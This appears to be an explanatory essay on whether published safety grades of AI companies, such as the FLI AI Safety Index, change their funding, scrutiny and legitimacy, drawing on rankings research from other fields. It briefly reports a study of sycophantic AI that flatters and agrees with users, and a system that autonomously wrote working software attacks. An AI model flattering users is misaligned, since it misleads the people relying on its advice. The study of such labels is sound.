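# Do published risk rankings of AI developers or countries change the resources and treatment they receive?

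## What a published risk ranking is, and which exist for AI

Institutes, individual researchers and governments publish assessments that mark some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) as riskier, or less careful, than others. These assessments are all loosely called rankings, whether they are letter grades, percentages, league tables, lists of names or legal categories. On 7 July 2026, for example, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Seven outside experts graded the safety practices of nine AI companies on the scale that American schools use. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and three companies failed.

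| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
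| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Only Meta has a better overall grade than in the edition of December 2025, when it got a D. OpenAI slipped from C+ to C, Z.ai from D to D-, and xAI and DeepSeek from D to F. Mistral is new. (The running text of FLI's long report gives OpenAI a C+, but the tables have C, and C is what a score of 2.28 earns if C+ starts at 2.3.)

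An F has no automatic consequences, and FLI cannot fine xAI or switch off its data centres. Its stated aim is to create "reputational pressure" by making safety practices visible and comparable, as a counterweight to competition that may reward profit over safety. This depends on investors, customers, engineers looking for a job, reporters or officials treating a company differently because of its grade. It is hard to check whether they do, because most of the evidence the reviewers used was already public. A customer who dropped xAI's chatbot Grok in August might have been reacting to the F or to the same news reports about Grok that the reviewers had read. The label effect is the part of the change in treatment that comes from publishing the label, rather than from the risk it reports.

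### Five kinds of label

Strictly, a ranking orders actors against one another, so one can rise only if another falls. The Arena leaderboard, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) consults when choosing companies to grade, ranks AI models by capability. A rating or grade scores each actor against a fixed standard, which all could in principle pass or fail. FLI's letter grades are ratings, because FLI gave its reviewers grading scales based on absolute standards. In practice the distinction blurs, because the report containing these grades also ranks the companies. It says that Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth, xAI dropped from fourth to seventh and Mistral came "dead last". Z.ai is one place above Alibaba Cloud on a difference of 0.01 points.

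A list is a published, unranked set of named actors judged deficient or dangerous. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, a number of companies promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify and contain catastrophic risks from their models. A footnote in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that had made this promise but had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

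A designation comes from an authority and carries legal or contractual consequences. The European Union's AI Act has one for general-purpose AI that poses "systemic risk". Providers of AI in this category have legal duties that other providers do not. An index combines several indicators into a score and appears in repeated editions. The FLI index is in its fourth edition. An index usually consists of ratings, which readers can sort into a ranking.

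### Danger, safeguards and disclosure

A published label with "risk" in its headline may measure an AI developer's danger, its safeguards or its disclosure. Danger is what the developer's systems could do, or have done, through misuse or by escaping control. Safeguards are what the developer does about that danger, such as testing before release, protecting the model from theft and setting rules for when to stop. A developer with strong safeguards can still be more dangerous than one with weak safeguards, just as a chlorine plant with excellent valves is more dangerous than a bakery with no fire drill. Disclosure is how much of all this the developer tells the public, which is separate from how dangerous its systems are or how good its safeguards are.

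Few published scorecards measure danger. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, comes close with its RiskRubric scorecards, which rate the risk of individual AI models so that businesses can decide which to approve for use. Governments also judge danger when they restrict a particular system. The well-known indices of AI companies grade safeguards or disclosure, and events in the summer of 2026 showed that such grades can differ greatly from a rating of danger.

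Anthropic ranks first in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index. The introduction to the index report describes Anthropic's Mythos, a system that found thousands of unknown flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. It also reports that when Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, in June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days on national security grounds. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which ranks second, also limited access to a model, GPT-5.6, because the US government had asked for time to assess what it could do. OpenAI first gave the model only to "trusted partners" and released it to the public on 9 July, two days after the index appeared.

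DeepSeek, one of the three failing companies, had no model among the ten most capable when FLI chose its companies in April. (It released V4 later.) FLI kept it in for one more edition because of its sustained investment in advanced research. FLI also includes at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, which is presumably part of why Mistral, another failing company, is there. So DeepSeek and Mistral may well have had less dangerous systems than the top two companies, at least if danger means the most harm a system could do in the wrong hands.

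A weaker model with poor safeguards can still do plenty of harm. One of FLI's six domains, current harms, covers how models behave on safety benchmarks and what has gone wrong in practice, and xAI's F there reflects reports that Grok mass-produced sexual images of children. A low grade is therefore some evidence about harm, but it is poor evidence about who has the most dangerous technology, and readers easily confuse the two. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, took Anthropic's C+ to mean it was "the safest AI company in the world" and saw a contradiction in the company's reported link to a strike on an Iranian school. But a company can have the best safeguards of the nine graded and also sell to an army, and only one of the index's 37 indicators covers military use. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* more carefully describes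 the index as a benchmark of how vendors govern themselves, more than a ranking of products.

Safeguards are harder to separate from disclosure, because outsiders learn about safeguards mostly from what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute concedes it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and it cannot assess how much companies spend guarding their model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), because they rarely publish this.

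*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem with model weights. It divides eight promises that AI companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and scores 16 companies using only what they had published themselves. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. On the promise to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies got zero. A zero means that the search found no adequate public document. The company may protect its weights poorly, or it may protect them well and sensibly keep the details private. The companies had not even promised to publish this information. The 17% is a fair measure of how much they disclose about protecting their weights, but it doesn't show how secure the weights are.

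### How the AI indices arrive at their scores

Researchers were scoring AI companies' documents by 2023. That year, *AI Safety Policies*, a rapid review from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, compared six companies' published policies with what the UK government considered best practice. Amazon scored 58%, losing points partly because its policy did not mention model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish with a model. Four instruments have since become the usual references, and they differ considerably in how much they rely on judgement.

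FLI's index leaves the most to its reviewers' judgment. FLI's staff compile an evidence file on each company from public documents, press reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. Five of the nine companies answered the survey for the summer edition (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai). This was the first time xAI did not answer. The file covers 37 indicators in six domains. Each reviewer reads the file for the domains in their expertise and gives every company one letter grade per domain, weighting the indicators as they see fit rather than scoring each one. FLI averages the grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the seven reviewers disagreed. The reviewers, who include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, volunteered. FLI itself takes donations and makes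 grants.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and co-authors at other universities, is a 100-item checklist that measures only disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition. Of the 100 items, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy; 30 concern the model itself; and the rest concern its distribution and use. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. The team asks companies for a transparency report and collects public information itself for those that don't send one, which was the case for six of the 13. The companies can then clarify their practices and add to their disclosures.

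A company earns the point for publishing the information, so one that discloses enormous carbon emissions scores better on that item than one that doesn't disclose small ones. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Some of that fall is real, because several companies had stopped publishing some information. But the team had also rewritten the indicators and gone back to gathering some of the information itself, so the years are not strictly comparable. Wan and colleagues write that scores also depend considerably on how much effort a company puts into taking part. One of the authors, Kevin Klyman, took a job in October 2025 at Google, one of the 13 companies scored. The team had settled the scores before then, and another author reviewed his contributions.

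SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, now grades only companies' safety frameworks. Its first ratings, in October 2024, drew on everything a company had published. They scored companies out of five, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* set the threshold for "strong" risk management above four, which no company came near. The verbal labels were repeated more widely than the scores, and Chow (2024) used one in his headline, *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*. SaferAI later limited its ratings to frameworks because it reasoned that a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on the newer ratings, which use a scale from 0 to 100%.

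Stelling and colleagues' version has 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept in each area, for instance as a number of deaths for biological weapons. A framework scores 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25% if it partly addresses it, and more for fuller treatment. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". Among the twelve companies that had a framework to grade, Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, and Cohere the lowest at 8%; the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54%.

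These grades rate companies' documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. They give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. The criteria also don't measure whether a promised process is any good. Because of this narrow focus, Meta scores slightly above Google DeepMind here but well below it in the FLI index. SaferAI publishes its reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers who doubt a score can look up the reasoning behind it. This is especially useful for G42, which came third with 24%, because SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

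AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who launched it without funding or an organisation behind it. He lists actions AI companies could take to improve safety and gives each company percentage scores on them. Stein-Perlman (2025) graded seven companies in the scorecard as it stood in July 2025. Google DeepMind scored 26% on planning for the chance that dangerous capabilities arrive soon, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1% and the other four 0%. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that announced the rebuilt site, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. He last updated the scorecard in September 2025, more than a year ago.

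The instruments also draw on one another. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) takes the indicators and some of the evidence for its safety-frameworks domain from SaferAI, and uses AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research in its existential-safety domain. FLI does its own scoring, but when two of these scorecards agree that a company is doing badly, their findings are not fully independent.

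### What a label could change

Treatment means how others act toward the labelled developer or country, and it has three parts: resources, scrutiny and legitimacy. Resources are capital, customers, staff, computing power and, for countries, aid. Scrutiny is inspection, investigation and press attention. Legitimacy is acceptance as the sort of company that legislators consult or government that others sign agreements with.

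Stelling and colleagues expect their scores to help regulators find gaps in the law, investors gauge their exposure, businesses that build on a model see what liability they might inherit, and campaigners press for rules. They think reputation matters most where it affects hiring or relations with regulators. The FLI index did get press attention on the day it came out, when Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the reviewers' complaint that four leading companies had weakened their promises to pause.

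The three outcomes can change independently of one another, often for reasons unrelated to any index. Within a few months in 2026, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract and the Commerce Department suspended one of its products, but Anthropic kept the best safety grade in its industry. It lost the contract because it refused to give the military unrestricted use of its model, and the product was suspended because of what the model could do. Simply comparing grades with treatment could therefore wrongly suggest that good grades cause trouble with the US government.

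A label can also change what it describes, because people and organisations behave differently when someone is measuring them. Sociologists call this reactivity. Stelling and colleagues worry about one form of it, in which a company makes strong commitments mainly for the sake of its reputation. If the change in treatment or behaviour alters the actual risk, and the next edition reflects that, the result is a feedback loop that could raise or lower the risk. Safety researchers might stop applying to a company with an F, leaving it with worse safeguards a year later, or embarrassment might lead the company to hire them. Other reactions don't change the risk, such as when a developer gains a point on the FMTI by publishing how much water it used to train its model.

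## Telling the effect of the label from the effect of the risk

The effect of a label is T₁ − T₀, where T₁ is the treatment a developer or country receives once the label is published. T₀, the counterfactual, is the treatment it would have received at the same risk without the label. Nobody can observe T₀ for a developer that has a label, so researchers use a substitute, such as a similar developer without the label or the same developer at an earlier date.

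Only the label is missing in T₀. The risk is still there, and so are the newspapers, the lawsuits and the gossip among engineers. Suppose an investor learns from an index that a company has no plan for handling a dangerous model, and sells her shares. Her sale is part of the label effect, even though the missing plan is a real risk, because she wouldn't have known about it otherwise. If she had already read about it elsewhere and was going to sell anyway, the label had no effect on her sale.

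### Why low grades and poor treatment go together anyway

Simply comparing well-graded actors with badly graded ones can be misleading. Meyer, Hanson and Hickman (2017), in *Perceptions of Institutional Quality*, studied US News & World Report's college rankings from 2004 to 2013. Liberal arts colleges ranked 51st to 100th got about 44% fewer applications than those in the top 50. For national universities, the gap was about 20%. But good colleges attract more applicants whether or not US News ranks them, so quality may explain both the rank and the applications.

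People may also know about the quality, or the risk, before the label comes out. In *Do Report Cards Tell Consumers Anything They Don't Already Know?*, Dafny and Dranove (2005) studied the report cards on private health plans that Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, mailed to 40 million members in 1999 and 2000. They followed the plans' market shares from 1994 to 2002 and found that members learned about quality from both the cards and other sources in the market, but that the other sources mattered more. Someone who looked only at the years after the mailing could easily have credited the cards with all of that learning.

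The same event can also cause both the grade and the treatment, as the news reports about Grok could have done for xAI. The treatment can affect the grade too, since a company short of money may cut its safety staff and get a lower grade next time.

These problems can also make the label effect look smaller than it is. If the most capable developers tend to get good grades and also attract officials' attention, as Anthropic did in 2026, a raw comparison will hide any extra scrutiny that a low grade brings.

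### Four premises

The claim that labels change treatment rests on four premises:

1. The people who control money, inspections or approval see the label.
2. They learn something new from it, or it gives them a rule to apply.
3. They act on it.
4. The labelled actor depends on them.

If any of these is false for a group of people, the label has no effect through that group. Each of them is false in some cases.

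People often don't see the label. South Korea's health insurance reviewers graded hospitals from 1 to 5 on how well they treat heart attacks and put the results on a public website. In *The effect of public reporting of acute myocardial infarction*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 494 people and found that 61% knew little or nothing about this reporting. The figure for the public is probably higher, because the researchers recruited through friends of friends, and a third of the respondents worked in health care or had a relative who did.

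In other cases people see the label but it doesn't affect their choices. The Medicare cards included each plan's mammography rate, but Dafny and Dranove found that people's choice of plan was influenced by satisfaction scores and not by this rate. A label that tells people nothing new can still matter if a rule depends on it. A pension fund that may not hold bonds below a certain grade has to sell when a bond drops below it, even if its managers saw the trouble coming a year earlier.

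People can see and understand a label without acting on it. After Kim and colleagues explained the Korean grades, 92% of respondents said they would take them into account. But when asked where they would go with a heart attack, only 20% picked a hospital for its good rating, up from 10% before the explanation. Most (58%) still picked the nearest, which is sensible because a heart attack needs immediate treatment. Real patients may respond even less than people filling in a questionnaire. Schneider and Epstein (1998), in *Use of Public Performance Reports*, telephoned heart surgery patients in Pennsylvania, where a public guide had listed hospitals' death rates since 1992. According to MDedge, fewer than 1% said ratings had a moderate or major impact on their choice.

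Finally, the labelled actor may not need the people who react. Meyer and colleagues report that the top ten national universities in the US News ranking admitted about 12% of their applicants. Such a university could lose several thousand applicants over a bad ranking and still fill every place, though perhaps with slightly weaker students. Google pays for Google DeepMind, so the lab would lose little if venture capitalists avoided companies graded C.

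Some evidence suggests that people who choose AI models look at rankings. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use leaderboards, notes that companies often rely on ranking platforms when they pick a model for a task. But these platforms rank models by what they can do, and a company that checks them may never look at a safety grade.

### Just above and just below a cut-off

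Many labels depend on whether a score falls above or below a cut-off. Actors just below the cut-off get the bad label and actors just above it don't, although they hardly differ otherwise. Comparing these two groups is called a regression discontinuity design, and *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) describes it as one of the most credible ways to find causes without an experiment. The simplest version, which Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019) explain in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, has one continuous score and one cut-off, and the score alone determines who gets the label.

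Mizala and Urquiola (2007), in *School Markets*, used this design on a Chilean award for effective schools. The government sorts schools with similar pupils into more than a hundred groups and scores each school on an index, mostly from test results. In each group, the highest-scoring schools win, up to the point where the winners enroll about a quarter of the group's pupils. Parents learn which schools won but not the scores, so a school that barely won looks the same to them as one that won easily.

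The researchers first checked whether schools near the cut-off were alike. Before the awards, winners had about eight more first-graders than losers on average, but the difference was less than one among schools close to the cut-off. Two years after the awards, schools that had narrowly won had 0.2 fewer first-graders than schools that had narrowly lost, once the researchers allowed for earlier enrolment. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a difference of more than about 1.5 pupils. Fees and the social mix of pupils didn't consistently change either.

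Mizala and Urquiola suggest that parents may care more about distance or classmates, may not have noticed the awards, or may have already known which schools were good. In each case, one of the premises above would fail. The award also came with a bonus for teachers, so the design can't separate the effect of the label from that of the money. But a bonus should, if anything, make a school more attractive, so the lack of an effect is more surprising.

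The design assumes that everything else that matters changes smoothly across the cut-off, and, as *Designing Discontinuities* (2023) puts it, that nobody can perfectly manipulate which side they land on. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) argues that public leaderboards of language models rank noisy estimates and so reward luck as well as ability. This is bad for someone choosing a model but helps a researcher using this design, because two models with adjacent ranks may differ in little but luck.

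Anticipation can spoil the comparison in two ways. If developers know the cut-off in advance, the cleverer or richer ones may push themselves just over it, so the groups on either side are no longer alike. Or everyone near the cut-off may work harder for fear of the label, including those who end up above it. The comparison misses this effect because both sides share it. For this reason, Mizala and Urquiola didn't try to measure whether the bonuses raised test scores.

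In an invented example, an agency scores 200 developers from 0 to 100 on safety and publicly flags everyone below 50. Over the next year, flagged developers lose 12% of their funding on average and unflagged ones lose 4%. The raw difference of 8 percentage points includes the effect of the flag, but also the effects of everything else that separates a developer scoring 20 from one scoring 85, such as what funders already knew about them. Among developers that scored between 47 and 52, the flagged ones lose 3 percentage points more than the unflagged ones. These developers are nearly the same apart from the flag, so this smaller difference is an estimate of how much funding the flag takes from a developer scoring about 50.

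The estimate of 3 points for the flag applies only near the cut-off, because there are no unflagged developers with a score of 10 to compare with the flagged ones. A developer with that score may have been so notorious that the flag had no effect on its funding, or funders may have been unaware of the risk and the flag reduced its funding by 15%. We therefore can't attribute 3 of the 8 points to the flag and 5 to the risk for every developer.

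Even there, 3 points may not be exactly T₁ − T₀, because the list may also affect the unflagged developers. Funders may be reassured that a developer isn't flagged, and move money to it from its flagged neighbours. Suppose both groups near the line would have lost 7% without the list, but with it the flagged developers lose 8.5% and the unflagged ones 5.5%. The difference is still 3 points, but the list increased the flagged developers' loss by only 1.5 points and reduced the unflagged developers' loss by the other 1.5.

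The gap between the two estimates can be just as large in real data. Meyer and colleagues studied the printed US News guide, which listed the top 50 colleges on its first page and the rest on later pages. Applications fell by only 2% to 6% when a college dropped past 50th place, compared with the raw gaps of 20% and 44%, and the magazine's quality score showed no sudden drop at that point. Because they controlled for the previous year's applications, their estimate is probably closer to the effect of one more year off the first page than to the effect of many years off it. It measures the effect of being easy to find, so we can infer little from it about the effect of falling from 20th to 21st.

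The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) letter grades also have cut-offs. OpenAI narrowly missed a C+ in July 2026, but FLI graded only nine companies, and too few others were near that cut-off for a comparison.

### Before and after publication

An event study follows actors over time and checks whether their treatment changes when the label comes out. To allow for changes that affect everyone, researchers usually subtract the change among unlabelled actors, which makes it a difference-in-differences:

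label effect ≈ (labelled actors after − labelled actors before) − (unlabelled actors after − unlabelled actors before)

Studies of the "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering compare countries before and after listing in much this way.

This comparison works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the label. Researchers often plot both groups for the period before the event and accept this assumption if they see no significant difference. *Making Event Study Plots Honest* (2025) calls this inference statistically invalid. With few actors and noisy data, a real difference in trends can easily fail to reach significance.

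The method also assumes no anticipation. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that this assumption, taken literally, is trivially true, because a future event can't affect the past. Researchers actually worry that people who know about a plan will change their behaviour before it takes effect. AI companies know that an FLI grade is coming, because FLI sends them a survey first.

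*Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (2021) works out which way this biases the result. In the example of the invented agency, the true effect of a flag might be a 3-point loss of funding. If funders hear about the list early and withdraw 1 of those points before it comes out, the "before" figure is 1 point too low, and the measured loss is only 2. If developers who expect a flag raise 1 extra point of funding first, the "before" figure is 1 point too high, and the measured loss is 4.

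If a ranking may have leaked before publication, one remedy is to start the comparison earlier, before anyone could have known about it. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (2025) describes this approach for share prices. The researcher picks a period before the event in which leaks may have happened and assumes the event had no effect before that period. The drawback is that more unrelated things can happen in the longer window.

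The same work also requires either that the event affects securities regardless of their characteristics, or that its timing is unrelated to whatever else is moving the market. Risk labels often break both conditions, because governments tend to act after an incident and raters choose when to publish. Sometimes another event also happens at about the same time by chance. An event study of OpenAI's customers around FLI's July index would mostly measure the effect of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released to the public two days later.

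### A new method, the same conduct

A rater sometimes changes its method, which changes grades even though the rated actors have done nothing differently. In April 2010 the credit-rating agency Moody's moved American local governments from a special municipal scale to the one it used for other borrowers. This raised the ratings of more than 18,000 municipal borrowers without any change in their credit risk, according to *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure*. Borrowers whose ratings stayed the same can serve as the comparison group. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018) used the change in *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing* to show that ratings matter to investors and borrowers even apart from regulations that refer to them.

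*Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* (2021) objects that Moody's had discussed the purpose of the change since 2002 and had published the conversion formula before applying it. The new grade therefore contained little information for most bonds, and the paper takes the reaction as evidence that investors are fixated on ratings. This is a good objection to the claim that ratings inform investors, but it hardly weakens the evidence for a label effect, because an investor who reacts to a grade she could have calculated weeks before is reacting to the label alone. If more attentive investors had already traded on the formula, the reaction on the day of the change understates the total reaction.

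Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, used natural experiments in the US News college rankings, including changes to the magazine's formula, to estimate that moving up one rank brings a college about 1% more applications. They found no effect of rank when the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, even though students could still have worked out the order from the available quality data and method. Apparently, students responded to the order only when the magazine published it.

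This design assumes that the change of method is unrelated to anything the actors did, and that the new grades aren't simply better measurements. If a rater fixes a flawed formula, the new grades may give people real information about the risk. In the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), the indicators and the companies' conduct changed at the same time. Using the new indicators as an experiment would require scoring the same documents under both versions to see how much of each company's change in score came from the new rules.

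### Showing the label to some people and not others

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign the label at random, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, including what they already knew. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) did this with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI system, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. Some participants saw no label, some saw a basic notice that they were dealing with an AI, and others saw a warning about sycophancy or about its effects.

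The basic notice made no detectable difference. The two stronger warnings lowered people's moral trust in the system by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, which is small, and their trust in its performance by 0.11. Before collecting data, the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. The warnings had little effect on how far people followed the system's advice. Evidence on positive labels is also mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which trust labels for AI raised users' trust and another that found no evidence of this.

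Researchers have run similar experiments on investors who judge countries. Applying the results to real decisions means assuming that people treat a label on a screen as they would if their own money or job were at stake. The experiments also measure only the participants' reactions, so they can't show whether the labelled actor depends on those reactions.

An experiment in real markets can separate the effect of a label from the effect of the risk it describes. Andrabi, Das and Khwaja (2017), in *Report Cards*, gave school report cards to a random half of 112 villages in Pakistan. Each card showed a child's own test score and the average for every school in the village, according to the American Economic Association. Test scores rose by 0.11 standard deviations, primary enrolment rose by 4.5% and private schools' fees fell by 17%.

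Anticipation could still bias an experiment like this. If schools in the other villages had expected cards the following year, they might have started to improve early, making the measured effect smaller than the real one. The cards also gave parents the scores themselves, so the experiment compares publishing information with publishing nothing and doesn't show whether a grade alone would have had the same effect. But it compares whole villages, so its results include the schools' reactions as well as the parents'. Private schools presumably cut their fees because they depended on parents who could now compare them with nearby schools.

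## Money: investors, lenders and customers of rated organisations

When an investor sells shares in a badly rated company, another investor pays for them, so the company loses no money that day. Companies get money from investors only when they issue new shares or borrow, and from customers when they sell something. Selling can hurt a company later by lowering its share price, which means its next share issue raises less, but that effect is indirect and may be small. A rating can therefore lead investors to trade billions of dollars of shares without costing the company anything, while a bank's refusal of a much smaller loan can stop it from building a factory.

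The best studies of how ratings affect investors, lenders and customers cover finance, restaurants and hospitals. None covers an AI developer, so this section's claims about AI are inferences from other fields.

### Morningstar's globes

On 1 March 2016 the research firm Morningstar gave more than 20,000 mutual funds a sustainability rating of one to five globes. Mutual funds pool savers' money and invest it in many companies, and the rated funds held over $8 trillion. In each category of fund, the best 10% got five globes and the worst 10% got one. Morningstar calculated the ratings from the funds' holdings and another firm's scores for the companies they held. Both were already public, so investors could have calculated the ratings themselves with enough effort.

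Hartzmark and Sussman (2019), in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, treated the launch as a natural experiment, because the funds were the same on 2 March as on 29 February but anyone could now see at a glance how sustainable they were. They tracked the money investors put into each US fund, minus withdrawals, until January 2017. Before the launch, funds that would later get one globe and funds that would get five had similar flows. Afterwards, one-globe funds lost 0.44% of their size per month relative to three-globe funds, and five-globe funds gained 0.30%. Controlling for past returns, fees, size, age and Morningstar's older star rating barely changed these figures. The gain is statistically less certain than the loss. They estimate that over 11 months the ratings took $12 billion to $15 billion out of one-globe funds and brought $24 billion to $32 billion into five-globe funds.

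Mutual funds were shrinking at the time, so much of the five-globe gain was probably money that would otherwise have left, rather than new money "brought into" the funds. The average fund lost 0.4% of its size per month, one-globe funds lost 0.9%, and five-globe funds stayed about level.

Morningstar also printed each fund's exact percentile and raw score in smaller type beside the globes. Once the researchers accounted for the globes, neither number had a detectable effect on flows. Investors responded to the best and worst ratings, but not to whether a fund had two, three or four globes. Funds at the 10th and 11th percentiles received different ratings even though they hardly differed.

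Ordinary investors reacted in much the same way as pension funds and other institutions, so the rules some institutions have about what they may hold can't explain the whole result. When Hartzmark and Sussman showed the ratings to business students and online participants, both groups expected five-globe funds to earn more and to carry less risk. The researchers found no sign that five-globe funds did earn more over 11 months, but that period is too short to settle the question.

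The reaction may have been unusually strong, because the launch came with a marketing campaign and, for a while, people searched Google for the sustainability rating about as often as for the star rating. Another reason for caution is that Morningstar supplied the data and Sussman sat on one of its advisory boards, which the paper discloses.

The funds gained or lost this money, and fund managers usually charge a percentage of what they manage. But when a fund shrinks, the companies it invests in, such as oil companies, don't lose any cash, because the fund sells some of its shares in them to other investors.

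### Share prices and the company behind the shares

*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023) examines what happens to companies when their environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings change. It covers 3,665 listed US companies from 2013 to 2020, a period in which MSCI, one of the largest raters, upgraded companies 2,546 times and downgraded them 2,133 times. MSCI scores each company against others in its industry and converts the score into one of seven grades, from CCC to AAA. The researchers measured how much of each company ESG funds owned, and compared companies whose grade had just changed with companies whose grade had not. They counted a fund as an ESG fund if its name or strategy included words such as "green" or "sustain".

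Two years after MSCI downgraded a company, ESG funds held 13.1% less of it than just before the downgrade. After an upgrade, they held 17.1% more. The effect did not differ significantly between companies whose underlying score had moved a lot and those whose score had barely crossed a threshold, or with how much a company had changed its practices. The funds also adjusted slowly, which would be odd if the rating were telling managers something important about the company. Berg and colleagues conclude that managers mostly use the rating to show that they are complying with their fund's mandate. If so, the funds are responding almost entirely to the label rather than to new information about the company. Raters often disagree about the same company, but these funds seem to follow only MSCI, since rating changes by four of its competitors had no significant effect on their holdings.

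The percentages are large, but the holdings they apply to are small. Before a downgrade, ESG funds owned on average 0.059% of the company, so a 13.1% cut comes to less than 0.008% of its shares, or about $770,000 for a company worth $10 billion. All the ESG funds in the study together managed $71 billion in September 2020, when the companies were worth $36 trillion.

In the year after a downgrade, shares returned 2.37% less than expected, which would take $237 million off the value of the same $10 billion company. ESG funds probably couldn't have caused such a large fall by selling $770,000 of shares. Other investors may also follow MSCI's ratings, or part of the fall may reflect whatever trouble led MSCI to downgrade the company. The researchers found no unusual trend in fund holdings before the rating changes, which supports a label effect, but the price result is weaker evidence for one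 than the holdings result is.

Sustainalytics, the firm whose company scores lie behind Morningstar's globes, provided a cleaner test when it made a major change to its rating method. Berg and colleagues cite Rzeznik, Hanley and Pelizzon (2022), who found that share prices moved for the companies whose ratings changed most, but that the price pressure had subsided five months later.

Berg and colleagues found no significant change in companies' spending on buildings and equipment in the two years after an upgrade or a downgrade. This may be because a downgrade makes raising money only slightly more expensive. If the $10 billion company raised $500 million by issuing new shares, the new shareholders would own 4.76% of it without the downgrade and 4.87% with it. Few managers would cancel a factory over that difference. The only response the researchers found was in governance practices, which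 companies improved after a downgrade and let slip after an upgrade.

Researchers disagree about whether demand for green shares affects how much firms invest. Briere and Ramelli (2021) found that green firms invest more in quarters when that demand is unusually high, but Berk and van Binsbergen (2021) argue that ESG investors have a negligible effect on the cost of capital.

Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company are publicly listed, so these results suggest that a bad safety grade would probably have little effect on them through the stock market. A developer that pays for its computing power by selling new shares privately is more exposed, because an investor who declines to buy withholds money from the developer itself. Whether this hurts the developer depends on how many other investors want to buy the shares.

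### Companies that lost a grade because their country did

To isolate the effect of a credit rating on lenders, researchers need companies whose rating fell for a reason that had little to do with the companies themselves. Almeida, Cunha and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings*, found some by using the "sovereign ceiling", the rating agencies' policy of not rating a company above its home country's government. The agencies have relaxed the policy over the years but still don't often make exceptions.

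Suppose a country and one of its steelmakers are both rated A-, and a slightly weaker steelmaker is rated BBB+, one step lower. If an agency cuts the country to BBB+, it will probably cut the stronger steelmaker too, while the weaker one can keep its rating. Any problems in the country's economy should hurt the weaker steelmaker at least as much as the stronger one, so if the stronger one suffers more, the likely cause is its downgrade.

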